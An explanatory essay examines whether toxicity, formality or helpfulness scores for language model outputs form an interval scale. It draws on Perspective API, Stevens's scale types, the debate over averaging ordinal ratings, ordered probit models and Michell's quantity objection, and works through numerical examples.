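# Can the toxicity, formality or helpfulness of model outputs be measured on an interval scale?

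## What a score such as "toxicity 0.7" claims

Developers and researchers routinely have people or other AI models score a language model's outputs for attributes such as toxicity, formality or helpfulness. Developers then average the scores, rank models by them, filter training data with them and train new models to raise or lower them. Much of this arithmetic treats the scores as an interval scale, on which equal numerical differences stand for equal differences in the attribute. Celsius is an interval scale because the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same difference in temperature as the step from 20 to 30. Whether toxicity scores form an interval scale depends on how they were produced and on what toxicity is like. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, observes that AI evaluation rarely engages with measurement theory, and asks for measures with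 a stated scale type.

### Five ways to arrive at 0.7

Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, the manual for the filters on Google's Gemini models, includes an example of such a score. The sample code tells Gemini 2.5 Flash to be as mean as possible and asks it for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. The filter blocks the reply and returns a harassment score of 0.716, which rounds to 0.7. Harassment is closely related to toxicity, and at least five different procedures could give such a reply a score of 0.7.

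The number could be the probability that a reader would call the text toxic. Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google, returns scores of this kind. A GitHub user quotes an example from its developer documentation, in which a score of 0.8 for the comment "You are an idiot" indicates that 8 out of 10 people would perceive it as toxic.

The score could also be the share of people who have already called a comment toxic. According to notes copied from Perspective's documentation in ModsysML's *Google*, between 3 and 10 crowdworkers tagged each training comment as toxic or not, and its label was the share who said yes. If seven out of ten said yes, the label was 0.7. With three raters, it could only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1.

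A score of 0.7 can also come from a graded question. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, participants rated comments as "not toxic" or as "slightly", "moderately", "very" or "extremely toxic". If those answers are numbered 0 to 4 and their mean is divided by 4, a mean of 2.8 becomes 0.7. Five raters who answer 3, 3, 3, 3 and 2 produce that score, but so do five who answer 4, 4, 4, 2 and 0, even though three of them find the comment extremely toxic and one finds it not toxic. Raters gave mixed answers for 85% of the comments in that dataset.

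Many evaluators now replace human readers with an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or compare texts, and ask it for a number between 0 and 1. The 0.7 is then just the number the model writes.

Lastly, 0.7 could be a latent score, a position on an unobserved continuum that a statistical model estimates from ratings or comparisons. Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech* describes a collection of 39,565 social media comments with scores of this type, each combining answers to ten graded questions. A comment scoring above 0.5 is roughly hate speech, one below −1 is supportive or counters hate, and scores in between are neutral or ambiguous. On this scale, 0.7 is just above the hate speech threshold and does not mean 70%. Latent scores are often expressed in logits, the natural logarithm of odds, so a probability of 0.7 (odds of 7 to 3) equals 0.85 logits. Equal steps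 in probability are unequal in logits. Going from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.41 logits, while going from 0.85 to 0.95 adds 1.21.

### Probability and intensity in the Perspective API

Much of the published work on toxicity relies on Perspective, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered free since 2017. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 to filter their training text. The service will run until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

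In Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The score estimates the share of readers who would see a comment that way, not how toxic they would find it, so a milder comment can score higher than a more severe one. Suppose nine readers in ten would call a mild insult toxic, while only five in ten would notice that another comment is a veiled threat, and those five would find it frightening. The insult would score 0.9 and the threat 0.5, although most people would consider the threat more severe.

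Google's newer filters give separate scores for the probability of harm and its intensity, which Google calls "severity". The stubbed-toe reply has a probability score of 0.716 and a severity score of 0.308. In another sample response from the same manual, hate speech and harassment have the same probability score to two decimals, 0.11, but severity scores of 0.28 and 0.19. Google Cloud notes that either score can be high while the other is low. However, a score's name doesn't reliably show what it measures. The "severity score" in AWS's *Score definitions*, which runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, measures how closely a text matches the definition of a safety check.

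To measure intensity, Jigsaw collected different data. In announcing a public competition, it acknowledged that each individual may set the bar for "toxic" differently and asked which of two comments is worse (the announcement is reproduced in SJSU's *Kaggle Competition Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments*). According to *Which one is more toxic?* (2022), expert raters marked the more harmful comment in each pair, and a majority vote settled the label. Contestants then scored about fourteen thousand comments, and Jigsaw compared their scores with the human choices. This comparison uses only the order of the scores, so squaring all of a contestant's scores, if they were positive, would not have changed the contestant's rank.

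The Perspective score needs care even when read as a probability because, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, Jigsaw normalised it against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, a mix that no real forum resembles. If 0.7 is a correct probability under that even split, the odds that the text is toxic are 7 to 3. On a forum where 5% of comments are toxic, Bayes' rule turns the same evidence into a probability of (0.05 × 7) / (0.05 × 7 + 0.95 × 3), or about 11%. Scores in the middle of the range are also ambiguous. The notes that ModsysML copied describe comments between 0.3 and 0.7 as ones "about which the model is uncertain", so a 0.5 might reflect divided readers or an unsure classifier. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the score does not correspond to prevalence, severity or agreement among annotators, and the "8 out of 10 people" reading is best taken as Jigsaw's aim.

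### Stevens's four scale types

The terms for classifying such numbers come from a dispute in psychology. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation can be measured. After seven years its members still disagreed, mainly about what "measurement" means. To resolve the dispute, Stevens (1946) proposed in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that there are several kinds of measurement, distinguished by which recodings of the numbers leave the scale as good as before. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, use the term "admissible transformation" for such a recoding, which loses none of the information in the scale.

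| Scale | Admissible transformations | Example | What the numbers convey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one replacement | numbers on football players | same or different |
| Ordinal | any order-preserving function | Mohs hardness of minerals | more or less |
| Interval | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | Celsius and Fahrenheit | how differences compare |
| Ratio | x′ = ax, with a > 0 | length, mass, absolute temperature | how amounts compare |

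Mineralogists establish Mohs hardness with a scratch test, in which the harder mineral scratches the softer. The test gives only an order, so any numbers in the same order will do. Suppes and Zinnes give the example of recoding 1, 3, 5 and 7 as −5, 5, 289 and 993. This changes the gaps between the numbers, but gaps carry no information on an ordinal scale. Fahrenheit temperatures can be recoded in far fewer ways. One may multiply by 5/9 and subtract 160/9 to get Celsius, or choose some other unit and zero, but squaring the readings would make equal temperature differences unequal.

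Stevens thought that most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal. His 1959 table, reprinted in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw scores under "ordinal" and standard scores, with a question mark, under "interval". The question mark is justified, because standardising a score by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation only shifts and rescales the numbers. Dividing a 0-to-4 rating by 4 also only rescales them. Neither operation shows whether equal differences between scores represent equal differences in what is being measured.

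Suppes and Zinnes insist that a score's scale type depends on the facts the numbers represent, so it can't be read off the numbers alone. Suppose seven of ten raters call a text toxic. The proportion who did so is exactly 0.7, on a scale with a natural zero and no recoding allowed. But if the same 0.7 is used to measure how toxic the text is, it may at most rank the text against others.

### Statements that survive recoding

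If two sets of numbers represent the facts equally well, a conclusion that holds for only one set cannot be about the facts. Suppes and Zinnes therefore define a numerical statement as meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays constant under every admissible transformation. In their weather example, yesterday's maximum is 100 °F and today's is 110 °F, a ratio of 1.10. In Celsius the maxima are 37.8 and 43.3 degrees, a ratio of 1.15, so "10% hotter" depends on the choice of temperature scale. Ratios of differences do not change. If the maxima on three days are 60, 79 and 99 °F, the first rise is 19 degrees and the second is 20, a ratio of 0.95. In Celsius the rises are 10.56 and 11.11 degrees, and the ratio is again 0.95.

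The same check works on three outputs with toxicity scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7:

| Version of the scores | A | B | C | B ÷ A | (C − B) ÷ (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, x | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Linear recoding, 50x + 10 | 20 | 30 | 45 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Squared, x² | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 4.0 | 2.75 |

If the scores form an interval scale, the first two rows are equally good and the third is not admissible. The scores then don't support the claim that "B is twice as toxic as A". They do support the claim that "the step from B to C is one and a half times the step from A to B", because the added constant b drops out of every difference and the factor a cancels when you divide one difference by another. If the scores are only ordinal, the third row is as good as the others. The claim about steps is then unsupported too, and a comparison of two averages can be as well.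 C is still more toxic than B, and B more toxic than A, which is enough for some purposes. For example, a filter that removes everything above 0.7 removes the same texts if someone squares all the scores and moves the cutoff to 0.49.

Statisticians have disputed these rules from the start. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that users of the typology ignore both the classical criticisms and later developments in data analysis. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, traces much of the dispute to two different aims. Some people want numbers that represent relations in the world, while others want numbers that predict, and a score can predict well without representing anything. The objection is a good argument against a ban on computing means. A team that uses toxicity scores to forecast user complaints may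 average them if that improves the forecasts, but better forecasts would not establish that equal drops in the score are equal drops in toxicity.

### Fixing the zero and the unit

Since a and b are free on an interval scale, a score of 0.7 has no meaning until two reference points are fixed. The Celsius scale assigns 0 and 100 to the freezing and boiling points of water and divides the distance between them evenly. Suppes and Zinnes describe the same procedure for a spring balance, in which one hangs two known weights on the spring, marks both deflections and spaces equal divisions between them. Equal divisions work here because the stretch of a spring is proportional to the force on it, a law physicists had already established.

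For toxicity, the reference points could be two texts. Suppose an instrument (the question or rubric, the response scale, and the rater or judge model with its prompt) gives a bland text P a score of 0.1, an abusive text Q a score of 0.9 and a new output 0.7. The new output then lies (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75 of the way from P to Q. Recoding the scores as 50x + 10 changes them to 15, 55 and 45, but the result is still 0.75. A reader who knows P and Q can interpret that number, provided the scale's intervals are equal. The two texts set the scale's origin and unit, but they don't show that equal differences in score are equal differences in toxicity, and toxicity has no counterpart to the spring law that would show this.

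The range from 0 to 1 can hide this gap. On a probability scale, 0 means that no reader would call the text toxic and 1 means that every reader would, but neither is an amount of toxicity. Once every reader agrees that a text is toxic, a worse text cannot score higher.

### Claims that can fail separately

Anyone who averages, subtracts and compares toxicity scores relies on several claims at once:

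- The order is right, so that an output at 0.7 is more toxic than one at 0.6.
- The intervals are equal, so that going from 0.6 to 0.7 is as large a change as going from 0.2 to 0.3. This presupposes that toxicity has amounts whose differences one can compare and add, and not only an order.
- The score means the same across raters.
- It means the same across contexts, such as languages, topics and communities.
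- It means the same across models, both those that write the text and those that judge it.

A scale with equal intervals also puts texts in the correct order, though a correct order does not guarantee equal intervals. Neither property guarantees that a score means the same thing in another language or in a later version of the tool. Celsius and Fahrenheit both have equal intervals, but 30 degrees is a summer day in Celsius and just below freezing in Fahrenheit. Toxicity scores have shown comparable shifts, with no known formula for converting them back. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) found in *Toxic Bias* that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than its English translation, enough that a moderator would act on four times as many tweets on average. Perspective's scores have also changed over time. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored a standard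 set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. The rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 language models in HELM, a widely used benchmark suite.

A score's scale type is separate from its reliability and validity. Reliability is whether repeated measurement gives the same result, and validity is whether the score captures the attribute that people want to measure. Stevens warned that scales of the same type need not be equally precise or accurate. A noisy thermometer may still have equal intervals, and a scratch test that gives the same order every time may still be ordinal. The number of characters in a comment lies on a ratio scale and can be counted without error, but it doesn't measure toxicity. A score with poor validity may not even rank texts correctly. Hartmann and colleagues report that on tweets from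 the US Congress, Perspective's scores reached an F1 of at most 0.33 against human coding of political incivility (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect classifier gets 1). That was the best result over all possible cutoffs, so no order-preserving recoding of the scores could have improved it.

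## What can be concluded from averages of ordinal scores

If ratings are only ordinal, the choice of numbers for the categories can decide which of two models has the higher average. Suppose raters score four outputs from each model from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Model A's outputs get 3, 3, 3 and 3, while model B's get 2, 2, 2 and 5. A has the higher mean, 3 against 2.75. If the five categories are instead numbered 1, 2, 3, 6 and 10, their order is unchanged, so the new numbers represent the ordinal ratings equally well. A's mean is still 3, but B's is now (2 + 2 + 2 + 10) / 4 = 4.

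Three of B's outputs are one category below A's, and one is two categories above, so B has the higher mean if the gap from 3 to 5 is more than three times the gap from 2 to 3. The gap from 3 to 5 is twice as large if the intervals are equal and seven times as large after the recoding. We can't tell from the eight ratings which ratio is closer to the truth about helpfulness.

### Comparisons that no recoding can reverse

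Some comparisons come out the same way whatever numbers the categories get. To find them, work out what share of each model's outputs falls in a given category or below it:

| Rating | A's share | B's share | B's share minus A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 or lower | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 or lower | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 or lower | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 5 or lower | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A's lead in the means is the sum of the first four entries in the last column, each multiplied by the gap to the next category. With equal gaps of 1, the lead is 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.25. After the recoding the gaps are 1, 1, 3 and 4, and the lead is 0.75 − 0.75 − 1 = −1.

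The gaps are always positive, so A has the higher mean under every order-preserving recoding if the last column has at least one positive entry and no negative ones. Economists call this condition first-order stochastic dominance. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *On Measurement Scales*, states it as G_A(x) ≤ G_B(x) for every x, with a strict inequality for some x, where G(x) is the share rated x or lower. If the column has a negative entry, widening the gap at that point enough gives B the higher mean. A fails the condition at 3 and at 4, but would have met it if B's best output had received a 3 instead of a 5.

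In real data, one group sometimes has the higher mean whatever numbers are assigned to the categories, as long as the numbers keep the categories in order. *Against Prohibition* (Larroulet Philippi) gives an example from the economist Richard Easterlin's 1974 study of income and happiness in the United States. In the richest group, 4% were "not very happy" and 41% were at most "fairly happy", compared with 13% and 68% in the poorest. Because the richest group had the smaller share at or below each of these levels, any numbers in the right order give it the higher mean.

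A weaker condition is enough if researchers know something about the shape of the scale, for example that it is concave, meaning that the gaps never grow from one category to the next. The recoding 1, 2, 3, 6, 10 is then inadmissible, and A needs only second-order stochastic dominance, which means that the running total of A's cumulative shares never exceeds B's and is lower at least once. Over the first four categories the running totals are 0, 0, 1 and 2 for A, and 0, 0.75, 1.5 and 2.25 for B, so A passes. A has the higher mean whenever three times the gap from 2 to 3 is larger than the sum of the two gaps above it, and this always holds on a concave scale because neither of those gaps can be larger than the gap from 2 to 3. Researchers would have to show that the scale is concave, though, and with toxicity ratings the step from "very" to "extremely" toxic could just as plausibly be the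 largest.

### The dispute over Stevens's prohibition

Stevens held that, strictly speaking, researchers should not compute means from ordinal scales. The best argument for this, which Larroulet Philippi takes from the psychologist Joel Michell, applies the test of Suppes and Zinnes to averages. By that test, a conclusion follows only if it holds under every admissible recoding. If we reject the test, the same eight ratings prove both that A is more helpful than B and that B is more helpful than A.

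The argument doesn't justify a complete ban on averaging ordinal scores. When one distribution dominates the other, the ranking of the means holds under every order-preserving recoding, so it follows from the data. Stevens himself wavered on the ban, and in a 1951 passage that Velleman and Wilkinson quote, he allowed the practice "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because it often led to fruitful results.

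Velleman and Wilkinson reject the idea that data have a fixed scale type. They describe a reception where guests received consecutively numbered raffle tickets as they arrived, and ticket 126 won. One guest checked the winning number against her own ticket, using it only as a label. She then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, using it as a count. One of the two statisticians, who had ticket 56, realised that he had arrived too early to win, using the numbers as an order of arrival. All three uses were correct. Velleman and Wilkinson also cite the statistician John Tukey, who pointed out that a slightly miscalibrated instrument doesn't have exactly equal intervals, yet treating its readings as mere ranks would throw away much of their information.

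But the guests could read the ticket in several ways only because they knew how the organisers had handed the tickets out. Tukey's example likewise assumes that the errors are small. Averaging helpfulness ratings on the same grounds would require comparable knowledge about the gaps between categories. Velleman and Wilkinson accept part of this when they advise analysts to check, after reaching a conclusion, whether the scale it requires is reasonable for the data.

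Larroulet Philippi thinks that researchers usually do know something about the sizes of the gaps between scores. The division into ordinal and interval scales covers only the two extremes, where they know nothing about the gaps or know that all of them are equal. A researcher who knows that no gap is three or more times as large as any other is somewhere in between. He argues that even Mohs hardness, the textbook ordinal scale, falls between the extremes. Friedrich Mohs scratched minerals against each other, but he also tested them with a file, noting how much they resisted and how much noise they made. He then chose his ten reference minerals so that the gaps would not be too uneven. Later measurements, made by pressing a hard point into each mineral, showed that he had largely succeeded. The last gap is far bigger than the rest, but each of the others is only about 60% larger than the one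 before.

Even that much regularity in the gaps would not guarantee the conclusion about A and B. If the gaps on the helpfulness scale grew by 60% at each step, the gap from 3 to 5 would be 1.6 + 2.56 = 4.16 times the gap from 2 to 3, and B would have the higher mean. Knowing that the gaps are "not wildly different" therefore doesn't settle the comparison, which depends on whether they satisfy a particular condition.

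Larroulet Philippi's Bayesian argument is about this condition. Let H be the hypothesis that A is more helpful on average, and let K be the condition that the gap from 3 to 5 is less than three times the gap from 2 to 3. Given the ratings, H is true exactly when K is. If H and K were independent before the ratings came in, Bayes' rule gives

P(H | ratings) = P(H)P(K) / [P(H)P(K) + (1 − P(H))(1 − P(K))]

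Someone who is 80% confident in K and starts with a probability of 30% for H ends up at 63% after seeing the ratings. The ratings raise the probability of H whenever P(K) is above one half, so ordinal averages can be evidence without being proof. A defender of the prohibition can't consistently assign K a probability of 50% in every case. If B's best output had received a 4, K would only require the gap from 3 to 4 to be less than three times the gap from 2 to 3. That condition is easier to satisfy, so it should have a higher probability.

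The weak point is the source of the confidence in K. If H starts at 50%, its final probability equals P(K), so if P(K) is a guess about the gaps, the conclusion about the models is also a guess. Larroulet Philippi grants that someone who knows only the order of the categories can't compare averages unless one distribution dominates the other. He considers the objection that a strict rule is safer than researchers' judgement, and replies that the rule applies maximum caution however good the scale is and would rule out a great deal of social and medical research.

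Mayo-Wilson argues in *Measured Inference* (2025) that each side of the debate over averaging ordinal scores is right about a different conclusion. In his example, a chief executive asks 50 randomly chosen employees how satisfied they are with the company's sexual harassment policies, on a scale from 1 to 7. Men average 3.2 and women 2.1, and the difference is statistically significant. She can conclude, without any theory of measurement, that men and women in the company answer the question differently. The test doesn't establish whether their attitudes differ or whether more women will leave.

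Mayo-Wilson uses a classic criticism of memory experiments by the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus to show how a conclusion about scores can differ from one about the attribute they measure. Suppose the probability of recalling a letter falls by 0.25 in one group and by 0.08 in another. The first group seems to forget faster, but if recall is not a linear function of memory strength, memory strength may have fallen by 0.2 in the first group and 0.3 in the second. According to Mayo-Wilson, a conclusion about the attribute can validly be drawn from the scores if it doesn't depend on the choice of unit or zero and the scores are an admissible scale for that attribute. To compare average helpfulness, then, the ratings must form an interval scale of helpfulness.

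Mayo-Wilson acknowledges that this requirement is sufficient but not always necessary. If every runner on one team finishes ahead of every runner on another, the first team has the faster average time, even if nobody recorded the times.

### How often the choice of numbers matters

According to the tutorial *Ordinal Models*, Liddell and Kruschke surveyed 68 psychology articles that analysed ordinal data, and every one used a metric model, which treats the ratings as quantities with equal intervals. Such models can find effects that don't exist, miss real ones and put two means in the wrong order. In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke warn that there is no sure way to detect these errors from a metric analysis. They recommend ordinal regression, usually an ordered probit model.

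An ordered probit model gives each output a latent score and assumes that these scores follow a normal distribution. Cut-points divide the latent scale into the rating categories, and they need not be evenly spaced. Suppose raters judge the helpfulness of 100 outputs each from models C and D as low, medium or high:

| | Low | Medium | High | Mean of ratings (1 to 3) | Mean in ordered probit | Standard deviation in ordered probit |
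|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10 | 70 | 20 | 2.10 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| D | 35 | 22 | 43 | 2.08 | 0.69 | 1.78 |

The last two columns use cut-points of 0 and 1, which fix the zero and the unit. C has the higher mean rating, but D has the higher mean in the ordered probit model, because D's outputs vary much more and a three-category scale compresses the extremes.

The ordered probit result isn't necessarily the correct one, because the model replaces the assumption of equal intervals with the assumption of a normal distribution. Bond and Lang (2018), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, show how much can depend on this. If the latent scale is itself only ordinal, one may stretch its upper end by replacing each position x with e^(cx), or its lower end by using −e^(−cx). For two groups with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, one of these stretches reverses the order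 of the means once c exceeds the absolute value of

2(μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₂² − σ₁²)

For C and D this is about 0.06, so a barely noticeable stretch of the lower end of the scale puts C ahead again. For comparison, a distribution with a standard deviation of 1 needs a c of about 1.29 to become as skewed as American incomes. Such a reversal is always possible unless the standard deviations are exactly equal.

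Bond and Lang applied the method to nine well-known findings about happiness, including its U-shaped relation to age and the effects of marriage, children and disability. The groups differed in variance in every case, and some stretch of the scale reversed each finding, so none held without an assumption about the distribution. In the accompanying article, Bond and Lang (2019) prove that the cumulative distributions of two groups will almost always cross in large samples. Schröder and Yitzhaki compared the average life satisfaction of men and women in 48 cases and found that simply recoding the categories could also reverse the gap in 47.

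Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, reply that a reversal can be possible without being plausible. They re-examine the finding that Americans did not become happier as national income grew between 1973 and 2006. As income rose, the shares of people who were "very happy" and "not too happy" both fell, the second by about half as much as the first. Average happiness therefore rises with income if the gap between "not too happy" and "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times the gap between "pretty happy" and "very happy". Yet even the most extreme recoding doesn't make that rise statistically significant (p = 0.13). Bond and Lang do get a significant rise when they strongly stretch the scale, because their method also lets happiness vary among people who gave the same answer. Kaiser and Vendrik consider such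 reversals speculative when recoding the answers can't produce them. In German survey data, they found reversals impossible or implausible for almost all the variables of interest.

How unequal the intervals are is an empirical question. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026), 1,127 people in Britain and the United States rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and then moved sliders to show how far apart they took the eleven answers to be. Kaiser and Lepinteur summarise the unevenness in a number C, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by its largest possible value. C is 0 if all gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. C averaged 0.17 in their preferred analysis, and most of their other methods gave values between 0.12 and 0.17. Very few respondents had a C above 0.5, and about 36% said they had wanted equal spacing.

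They then reanalysed 28,522 regression coefficients from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. About 60% of them could change sign under some recoding, but only about 25% could do so under recodings with a C of at most 0.20. Hardly any of the papers' main results that were significant at the 5% level changed sign within that limit. But about 85% of main results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 could lose significance within the same limit, whereas 95% of those with p-values below 0.001 stayed significant under any recoding.

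Recoding the scale changed the sizes of effects more easily than their signs. With equal intervals, the average effect of unemployment on wellbeing was two to three times as large as that of a one-unit change in the logarithm of income, and in the opposite direction. Under mild recodings, this ratio ranged from 2 to 5. If ratings of AI outputs behave similarly, the conclusion that a training method reduces toxicity is much safer than the conclusion that it reduces toxicity twice as much as another method.

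These figures suggest that many published results have the right sign, but they come from people describing their own lives. Human raters and LLM judges may space the categories differently when they judge the toxicity of someone else's text. The slider task also depends on the assumption that satisfaction has amounts and not just an order.

### Working with ordinal ratings

The simplest remedy is to report how many outputs fall in each category. All of A's outputs score 3 or higher, but only a quarter of B's do. The only output that scores 5 is B's. Both facts hold under any recoding that preserves the order of the categories, and the median categories also stay the same, 3 for A and 2 for B. If the ratings were for toxicity, that 5 might matter more than the other seven ratings together.

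How much more one outcome should count than another is partly a question of values. In an example from the statistics blog post *Ordinal data*, a death is worse than a heart attack, but is it worse than five heart attacks, or fifty? A developer can answer such questions openly, for example by counting one extremely toxic output as heavily as twenty slightly toxic ones. These weights express how much the developer minds each outcome, so they need not match the intervals between levels of toxicity.

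Rank-based tests are a common alternative to comparing means, but they don't remove the difficulty. If we pair every output of A with every output of B, A's output is better in 12 of the 16 pairs, and no order-preserving recoding of the scores changes that. But the count ignores how much better the output is in each pair, so it can't show which model is more helpful on average. *Ordinal data* similarly objects that a rank test also does arithmetic on numerical scores, with the ranks as the scores.

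Ordinal regression is useful when an analysis also has to account for different prompts or raters. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial with free software. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model of this kind in place of averaged judge scores. It estimates how strict each judge is and how hard each prompt is, without assuming that the thresholds between categories are evenly spaced. Any such model still makes assumptions, so it helps to check whether the standard deviations differ between groups, as they did for C and D. If they do, the ranking of the means may depend on the assumed shape of the distribution.

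Analysts can also state how unequal they think the intervals might be and test whether their conclusion survives. For A and B the results are:

| Assumption about the gaps | Can B overtake A? |
|---|---|
| All gaps are equal | No |
| Gaps never grow towards the top of the scale | No |
| No gap is more than 1.5 times any other | No |
| C is at most 0.08 | No |
| C is at most 0.17, the average for life satisfaction | Yes |
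| Only the order is known | Yes |

The recoding 1, 2, 3, 6, 10 is fairly extreme, with a C of 0.33, but a much milder one is enough to eliminate A's lead over B. By Kaiser and Lepinteur's formula, the two models tie at a C of 0.088, when the categories have the values 1, 2.02, 2.77, 3.88 and 5. A's lead therefore depends on the intervals being more even than the average respondent's in the slider study. For any important result, Kaiser and Lepinteur recommend reporting whether some recoding can reverse its sign or its significance, and the smallest C that would do so. If a conclusion is about the relative size of two effects, they also recommend giving the range of ratios.

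## Whether toxicity or helpfulness has amounts or only an order

It makes sense to ask how unequal a rating scale's intervals are only if those intervals have sizes. For toxicity, this assumes the quantity hypothesis, the empirical claim that an attribute has not only an order but also amounts whose differences can be compared and added. If the hypothesis is false, no distance exists between "slightly" and "moderately" toxic, so better data couldn't reveal one.

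Descriptions of ordinal scales often blur the difference between knowing only the order of some amounts and an attribute being only an order, according to Larroulet Philippi in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?* Someone may know that Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration drew a larger crowd than Donald Trump's in 2017 without knowing how much larger, but the crowds still differ by a definite number of people. If helpfulness is only an order, there is no definite amount by which one output is more helpful than another. It would then make no sense to assign a probability to a claim about the sizes of the gaps, as the Bayesian defence of averaging does.

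### The quantity objection

In 1860 the physicist Gustav Fechner claimed he could measure the intensity of sensations. The physiologist Johannes von Kries criticized Fechner in *Ueber die Messung intensiver Grössen und über das sogenannte psychophysische Gesetz* (1882). In his view, if someone calls one conversation ten times as boring as another, the claim has no meaning, so it can't even be false. By contrast, the statement that all the liquid water on earth weighs 100 kilograms is false but meaningful. The mathematician Jules Tannery argued that sensations change in kind as they grow stronger. For example, as an object in your hand gets hotter, warmth eventually turns into pain.

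Psychologists later called this the quantity objection. Its main defender today is Joel Michell, whose argument has four premises:

1. A score can have equal intervals only if differences in the attribute are comparable, so that one difference is larger than, smaller than or equal to another.
2. An attribute can have an order without having comparable differences.
3. For psychological attributes, researchers have evidence of an order, but they assume comparable differences without testing for them.
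4. In these attributes, successive steps differ in kind, so their sizes cannot be compared.

The first three premises imply that nobody has shown that psychological scores have equal intervals, and the first and fourth imply that nobody ever will. Larroulet Philippi notes that Michell sometimes asserts this stronger conclusion and sometimes says only that it is the most plausible one.

Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, distinguishes ordered attributes from quantitative ones. The levels of an attribute are ordered if they meet three conditions: if a is greater than b and b is greater than c, then a is greater than c; a and b are never each greater than the other; and of any two different levels, one is greater. For the attribute to be quantitative, its levels must also be additive. Whenever a is greater than b, there must be a level c such that a = b + c, and sums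 must not depend on the order or grouping of their parts.

Suppose that four texts, from most to least toxic, are W, X, Y and Z. The difference between W and Z must be larger than the difference between X and Y, which lies within it. But we can't tell from the order whether W and Y are further apart than X and Z. If the levels are 7, 5, 3 and 2, W and Y differ by 4 and X and Z by 3. If the levels are 6, 5, 3 and 1, W and Y differ by 3 and X and Z by 4. Michell, who works with ratios instead of differences, shows that order settles half of all such comparisons and that the other half depend on additive structure.

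The second premise is true, because a thing can have an order without having amounts. *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders* (Michell, 2012) revives an example from Immanuel Kant. The concepts human, primate, mammal, vertebrate and animal run from the most to the least specific. What distinguishes humans from other primates isn't the same kind of thing as what distinguishes primates from other mammals, so neither difference is larger. Some philosophers have rejected the premise, including Hastings Rashdall, who in 1899 found it startling that anyone could say "more" without implying a quantity. Kant's example is a series of concepts, though, so it is little evidence about whether toxicity is similar.

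### Steps that differ in kind

Michell calls an attribute a heterogeneous order when its degrees can be ordered but the differences between them differ in kind. Prisons, for example, can be more or less secure, but the factors that raise security at one level may be quite unlike those that raise it at the next.

Michell's most detailed example is a scale of functional independence in old age. It lists twelve abilities, from climbing stairs through bathing, walking and dressing to bowel control, which people typically lose in roughly that order. Someone who can do everything another person can, and one thing more, is more independent. But losing the ability to climb stairs is a different kind of loss from losing the ability to bathe, and Michell sees no common quantity called "independence" that each loss reduces by some amount. He thinks the same is true of personality traits, attitudes and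 mathematical ability, where hard problems require different knowledge and strategies from easy ones.

An attribute can stay homogeneous when the thing being measured changes in kind. Ice melts and the water later boils, but a degree of temperature is the same before and after each change. Michell accepts this example, but he claims that independence and ability themselves consist of parts that differ in kind.

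### Whether item response models test for amounts

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, dispute the third premise, that researchers never test the quantity hypothesis. They defend item response models, which give each person a position on a latent scale and each question a difficulty, and predict the probability of each answer from the two. These predictions can fail, and researchers regularly reject models that don't fit their data. In an item response model of AI output ratings, the text takes the place of the person.

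Borsboom and Mellenbergh grant that such a test never checks the quantity hypothesis alone. The model also assumes that the answers depend on a single attribute and that the probability of an answer follows a curve of a certain shape. If the model fails, any of these assumptions may be wrong. They reply that all scientific hypotheses are tested in groups, a view known as the Quine–Duhem thesis.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh also concede part of Michell's case. In classical test theory, the older approach, a person's "true score" is by definition the average over an infinite series of imagined repetitions of the test. No data can contradict this definition, so using it doesn't test anything. They also object to researchers who add up answers and declare the total a measurement. An average toxicity rating is open to the same criticism, because any set of numerical ratings has an average, even if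 toxicity has only an order.

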